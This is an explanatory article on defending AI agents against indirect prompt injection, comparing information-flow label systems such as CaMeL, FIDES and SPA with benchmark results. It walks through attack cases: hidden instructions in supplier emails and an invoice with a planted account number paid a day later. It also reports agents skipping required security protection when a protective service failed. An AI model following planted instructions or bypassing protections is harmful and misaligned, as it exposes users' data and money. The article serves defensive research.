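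This definition permits disclosures that are part of the task. An agent whose job is to send its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting reveals the calendar with or without an injection. In Dongol's branching example, an honest quarantined model would base its answer only on the email, so the reference agent never reveals the private notes. An injection can make the answer depend on the notes, so the attacker learns whether they contain a particular value even though every message passes the tag check.

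Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, checked this result along with verdicts on more than twenty other small agents. That makes the reasoning very reliable, but only for the simplified agents in the model. The analysis covers leaks but not attacks that cause harm without revealing data, such as making an agent post false bank details.

CaMeL's STRICT mode, which Dongol did not model, is intended to close this channel by also tagging each value with the conditions that led to it. In the example above, both sentences would inherit the private tag of `urgent`, and a policy that protects the quotes would block both. The user would then lose the acknowledgement even when nobody was attacking. It is simpler here to leave the quotes out of the quarantined model's input, so that its answer can't depend on them. This doesn't work for a task that requires private data to decide what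 to tell an outsider.

### Have any products adopted these designs?

Google describes a component of its Chrome browser called the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that checks the actions Gemini proposes while browsing. Google says the dual-model design and CaMeL partly inspired it. Google Cloud likewise describes the critic as isolated and highly trusted.

However, Chrome's main planner still reads web pages to decide what to do next, so Google calls it inherently vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. In CaMeL, the planner never reads such content. Chrome's design is therefore closer to the automated reviewers discussed earlier, which judge a call after a possibly misled model has proposed it.

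According to Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*, no mainstream agent harness (the software that runs the model in a loop and executes its tool calls) has adopted CaMeL or the dual-model design, though Sophos considers both promising. One likely reason is that an agent using a browser usually has to look at a page before it knows where to click, so a planner can't write out the whole task in advance. Reading one email thread and posting a date is much easier to plan, but a general-purpose assistant has to support both kinds of task.

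## Can a conversation continue safely after the agent has read untrusted content?

After the agent in the supplier example shows its summary, the user might write, "Shorten that and send it to the team." An ordinary agent can interpret "that" because the summary and the supplier's emails are still in its context, where a hidden line can still influence the model. CaMeL and the other isolated designs keep the emails away from the planner, but they mostly handle one request at a time. If software shows the planner earlier results so that it can interpret the follow-up, the supplier's text could then affect the tool calls.

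### An invoice read on Monday and paid on Tuesday

In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from Acme and keep its details. An attacker has put his own account number in the invoice, along with an instruction to the agent. Nothing harmful happens on Monday, because the user hasn't asked for a payment. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before.

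If the planner now reads the stored invoice to find out what the user means, the attacker's instruction can make it add calls to Tuesday's plan. Girrens and Wang call this a delayed planning attack. In a delayed execution attack, the software copies the attacker's account number from the invoice into the payment without the planner ever reading the invoice.

Hiding the stored invoice from the planner prevents the delayed planning attack but doesn't address the risk from the account number. To catch that, the software must still have a record on Tuesday that the number came from an outsider on Monday.

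### Labels for secrecy and trust

An information-flow label is a tag that records how secret a piece of data is and how far its source can be trusted. CaMeL's tags serve the same purpose. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a label with two parts, confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality is the set of people who may read the data. In the simplest version, integrity is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and data is untrusted if an outsider could have written any of it.

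Data that depends on two older pieces of data gets the stricter value for each part. In simplified notation, with R for the readers and I for the integrity:

(R₁, I₁) ⊔ (R₂, I₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(I₁, I₂))

A result is untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text that draws on both.

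Before a write, the software makes two checks, where D is the set of people who will be able to read what the agent writes:

- Integrity: I(call and arguments) = trusted
- Confidentiality: D ⊆ R(data sent)

Suppose only the user and the supplier were on the email thread. Costa and colleagues treat a user's own messages as trusted and public by default, which gives these labels:

| Data | Who may read it | Integrity |
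|---|---|---|
| The user's request and chosen date | Anyone | Trusted |
| The supplier's emails | The user and the supplier | Untrusted |
| A summary of the emails | The user and the supplier | Untrusted |
| A post with only the date | Anyone | Trusted, if the planner has not read the emails |
| A post with the summary | The user and the supplier | Untrusted |

The post with only the date passes both checks. The post with the summary fails both, because the team was not on the thread and the supplier could have influenced the text.

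A developer can also use either check alone. With only the confidentiality check, an injection could still make the agent post something, but only to people who are already allowed to read it. With only the integrity check, the agent could send private data to new readers, but no outsider could have influenced the decision. Costa and colleagues argue that such a disclosure can be assumed intentional.

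### One untrusted email and the rest of the conversation

It is hard to tell which parts of a model's context influenced an output. The safe assumption is that all of them did, so each output gets the combined label of the whole context. Once the model has read the supplier's emails, every call it proposes is untrusted and fails the integrity check. The agent could not post even the date the user typed, and it would remain blocked for the rest of the conversation.

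Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a system called FIDES to avoid this:

1. When a tool returns a result, the software compares the label of each field with the label of the planner's context.
2. If a field would make the context untrusted, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Other fields stay visible, so the planner might see when an email arrived but not what it says.
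3. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model process it. The quarantined model's answer goes into a new variable with its own label.
4. The planner can open a variable if it needs to, but this gives the context the variable's label from then on.

The planner can work step by step, without writing a complete program in advance. For "Shorten that and send it to the team", it could have the quarantined model shorten the summary, then pass the variable containing the result to the posting tool. The strict integrity check would block this post, so Costa and colleagues allow a looser policy for messages, in which the choice of tool and recipient must be trusted but the text may come from untrusted sources. This allows the follow-up if the team is permitted to read the text. As with CaMeL, untrusted content can still affect the wording.

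Sometimes the planner needs information from an email to choose the next step. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user wants the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them asks for a meeting. The planner has the quarantined model answer yes or no, and reads only that answer. FIDES can record an answer's type in the answer's label, because a yes or no carries one bit of information while free text can carry any amount. A policy can then let the agent act on a yes or no from an untrusted email. One bit is too little to carry an instruction, though an attacker could still get a bogus meeting into the calendar.

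The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo without these restricted answers, which most of its tasks don't need. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
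| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Adding label checks to an ordinary agent made it nearly useless in the Slack setting. Hiding values more than doubled the number of tasks the agent completed there, but it still completed only about half as many as an agent without protection. The travel setting is an exception because many of its tools may act on untrusted data as long as nothing private leaks. An ordinary agent could therefore use them freely, while FIDES had trouble using its variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Both models date from 2024, so current ones would probably handle variables better.

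The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the unprotected agent. Hiding values in variables reduced this to 21. Those attacks still worked because the planner could open a variable and follow the instructions it found there. Adding label checks reduced the number to zero.

That zero depends partly on how the researchers set up the test. They labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack could arrive in a field labelled trusted. A company would have to label its data without knowing where attacks will appear. The researchers also discounted some attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successful, including three against FIDES with label checks. One excluded category was attacks that change a text without changing the agent's actions. Inserting false bank details into a post that the user requested would probably fall into that category.

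### Carrying labels from one request to the next

Girrens and Wang designed their system, SPA, for agents that keep results between requests. Its planner writes one complete plan for each request before any tool runs, and software checks the labels throughout the plan. The invoice example would work like this:

1. On Monday the planner writes a plan to fetch the invoice and extract the amount and account number. The software checks the plan and runs it.
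2. The software stores each result with its label and a description, such as "payment details from the Acme invoice". The planner wrote the description before any tool ran, so the attacker could not put text into it.
3. On Tuesday the planner receives the new request, the earlier one and the descriptions of stored results, but not the results themselves. It works out which result the user means and writes a plan to retrieve the details and pay.
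4. The retrieved account number still has its untrusted label. If the company requires trusted arguments for payments, the software rejects the plan before any money moves.

In SPA, as in CaMeL, processing a value does not make it trusted. Like CaMeL's STRICT mode, SPA also tracks which steps depend on private data, so that data cannot leak through the choice of acknowledgement. FIDES deliberately leaves that channel open. Costa and colleagues argue that closing it would essentially mean blocking every outgoing call after the agent has read private data.

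Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on their extension AgentDojo-MQ, which turns each task into a conversation of two to five requests that build on earlier results. The attacker's text is present from the start, and the software scores the conversation after the last request. They used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model.

| Test | Label checks | Utility without attack | Attack success rate | Reuse of stored results |
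|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% | Not applicable |
| AgentDojo | On | 29.0% | 0.0% | Not applicable |
| AgentDojo-MQ | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% | 95.4% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | On | 35.3% | 0.2% | 89.9% |

The last column shows how often the planner retrieved an earlier result when it needed one and the software had stored it. If missing results count as failures, the figures are 80.1% and 73.4%. Either way, the planner usually found the right result from its description alone. This suggests that a conversation can continue without showing the planner what outsiders wrote.

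Splitting tasks into several requests did not make the agent perform worse, unlike in the multi-turn studies described earlier, possibly because each request needed only a short plan.

The attack success rates show little about the benefit of labels, because planning before reading stopped almost every attack even without label checks. The remaining 0.2% success rate on AgentDojo-MQ is about two of 949 runs. Girrens and Wang report two travel runs that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks although the software had rejected the plan, so the true rate may be zero.

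They also tried showing stored values to later planners, with label checks off. Utility rose from 62.5% to 65.9%, while the attack success rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.6%. But Girrens and Wang consider the attack a weak test of delayed injection, because it was not designed to persist until a later request. This benchmark therefore doesn't show how SPA would fare against an attack designed to persist, or whether hiding stored values would then be worth the lost utility.

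### Why legitimate tasks fail

With label checks on, about 53% of SPA's runs on AgentDojo ended because the plan broke a label rule. Typically, the plan passed outside data to a tool that required trusted arguments. Many legitimate tasks require this, such as paying a new supplier's bill or posting the delivery address from the supplier's email. A label records that an outsider supplied the value, but not whether the value is correct.

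Other tasks fail because the outside data determines what the agent should do. In some of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks most of these as intended, since an attacker who could edit the file could otherwise order a payment. Costa and colleagues found that the agent must see data before it can choose its actions or answer in 5.0% of workspace tasks and 10.0% of travel tasks, but in 43.8% of banking tasks and 42.9% of Slack tasks. Hiding values therefore limits an assistant for mail and calendars less than one that works through instructions in files or chat messages.

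Developers could avoid some of the loss with more precise rules. Under SPA, a call is only as trusted as its least trusted argument, so untrusted text blocks a post even if the user chose the channel. Girrens and Wang suggest separate requirements for each argument, as FIDES already allows, and separate labels for each field of a result. Better planning would also help. In one Slack task, GPT-4o fetched a list of all channels although the user had named the right one, and the list made its context untrusted.

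PACE, Li and colleagues' system for checking calls just before they run, is more permissive. It tracks where arguments and stored memories came from, but if the user's request authorises a call's effects, the tested version can restore the call even when this check would have blocked it. An agent using PACE completed at most three percentage points fewer tasks than an undefended agent. However, PACE loses part of its formal guarantee by restoring calls, because the guarantee holds only if the software keeps the block in place.

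### Simpler ways to continue

The easiest way to continue more safely without a full label system is to start a new session for the write. The user reads the summary, opens a new conversation and types, "Post in the team's channel that delivery is on 14 May." The agent then has none of the supplier's text in its context, and the user only has to type one extra sentence.

This protection disappears if the user pastes the summary into the new conversation, because the agent would treat the supplier's text as the user's own words. Memory carried over between sessions can cause similar problems. Dongol counts data kept from an earlier session among the secrets that an injection can leak, even if the current task never uses it. A fresh session should therefore start without such memory, or at least with nothing private or untrusted in it.

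Software can also withdraw tools during a session. Dongol proves that if the software permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent reads untrusted content, injections cannot leak anything that the task would not have revealed anyway. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call and, like the rest of his analysis, covers only leaks. It also depends on withdrawing the tools early enough. In one of Dongol's examples, the agent reads an attacker's email and then a secret before it loses the sending tool, so an injected call could send the secret first. Like Meta's one-way switch, this rule would stop the agent from posting once it had read the supplier's emails, so the user would need a new session for step 5.

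Deleting the emails after the agent has summarised them removes the white text from the context, but the summary may still pass on its instructions, because the model had read that text when it wrote the summary. The summary might say that "the supplier needs the other quotes forwarded to him", and the agent could treat this as a task in a later turn. Deletion works much better if the software keeps only values that can't contain instructions, such as a list of dates. But if the user then asks what the supplier said about packaging, the agent has to open the emails again.

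With endorsement, the user confirms a single value and the software treats it as trusted, while everything else from that source stays untrusted. Step 4 of the supplier task already works this way for the delivery date. On Tuesday, the software could show the user Acme's account number and ask them to confirm it before the payment. Girrens and Wang suggest this kind of endorsement as future work because it would allow more legitimate tasks.

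The protection an endorsement gives depends on what the user checks the value against. If they check the account number against the same invoice, they will confirm the attacker's number. Comparing it with an earlier payment to Acme, or calling a phone number they already had, would expose it. Costa and colleagues mention that software could also upgrade a document's label after a classifier finds no injection in it. That would save the user time, but a classifier that looks for instructions would probably miss a wrong account number, since the number isn't an instruction.

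Like the approvals discussed earlier, an endorsement should cover only the exact value or message. In another of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, but the software lets the agent make one send call with any content. An injected call runs first and sends the user's private data. This uses up the approval, so the software blocks the reply the user wanted to send.

### What a blocked agent does next

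Label checks lead to many refusals, which FIDES and SPA handle differently. When FIDES blocks a call, it notifies the planner, which can then try something else. SPA ends the request, because an agent that can keep revising an unsafe plan might eventually find a version that passes the checks.

Retrying should be safe if the software applies suitable checks to every tool that can write. If one tool has weaker rules than the others, an agent that is not allowed to post the supplier's text in the team's channel might, for example, put it in a shared document that the same people read.

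Ma and colleagues' experiments on recovery suggest that agents do find such routes. They are only indirect evidence about label checks, because the agents faced a failed protective service rather than a refused write. One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, continued without the required protection in 7 of 36 runs when the service could fail once, and in 20 of 36 when it could fail three times. Qwen Plus showed no such pattern. Agents also skipped required protection in 84 of 251 runs in which every service worked.

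ARGUS, Ma and colleagues' solution, ties each security requirement to the effect of an action. For example, an upload needs a valid scan of the file's current contents, whichever tool the agent uses and whatever steps it took before. If the agent changes the file after the scan, the scan no longer counts.

They compared three versions in 864 runs. The first had no defence, the second blocked unsafe actions with a generic message, and the third blocked them but also told the agent which requirements were missing and how to meet them. All 97 cases of lost protection occurred without a defence. But agents given only the generic message left many tasks unfinished when the protective service failed. GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with the generic message and 21 of 33 with guidance, while DeepSeek Flash completed 28 of 36 and 35 of 35. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed almost all its tasks with just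 the generic message.

The same idea could make label checks less frustrating. When the software blocks Tuesday's payment, it could tell the agent that the account number came from an outsider and that the user must confirm it. The message should be fixed text written by the developer, because quoting the invoice would put the attacker's words into the planner's context.

Permissions can also go out of date during a long conversation. In 112 scripted tests, Ma and colleagues waited until the agent had planned an action, then changed the authorisation, revoked it or made it impossible to check. A version of ARGUS that relied on the earlier authorisation stopped none of these actions, while a version that checked again just before each action stopped all of them. In a related payment test, raising a fee from 20 to 21 invalidated the earlier approval, even though the new fee was within the permitted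 limit. If the user confirms Acme's account number on Monday and the agent pays on Tuesday, the software should first check that the number hasn't changed and that the user is still allowed to make the payment.
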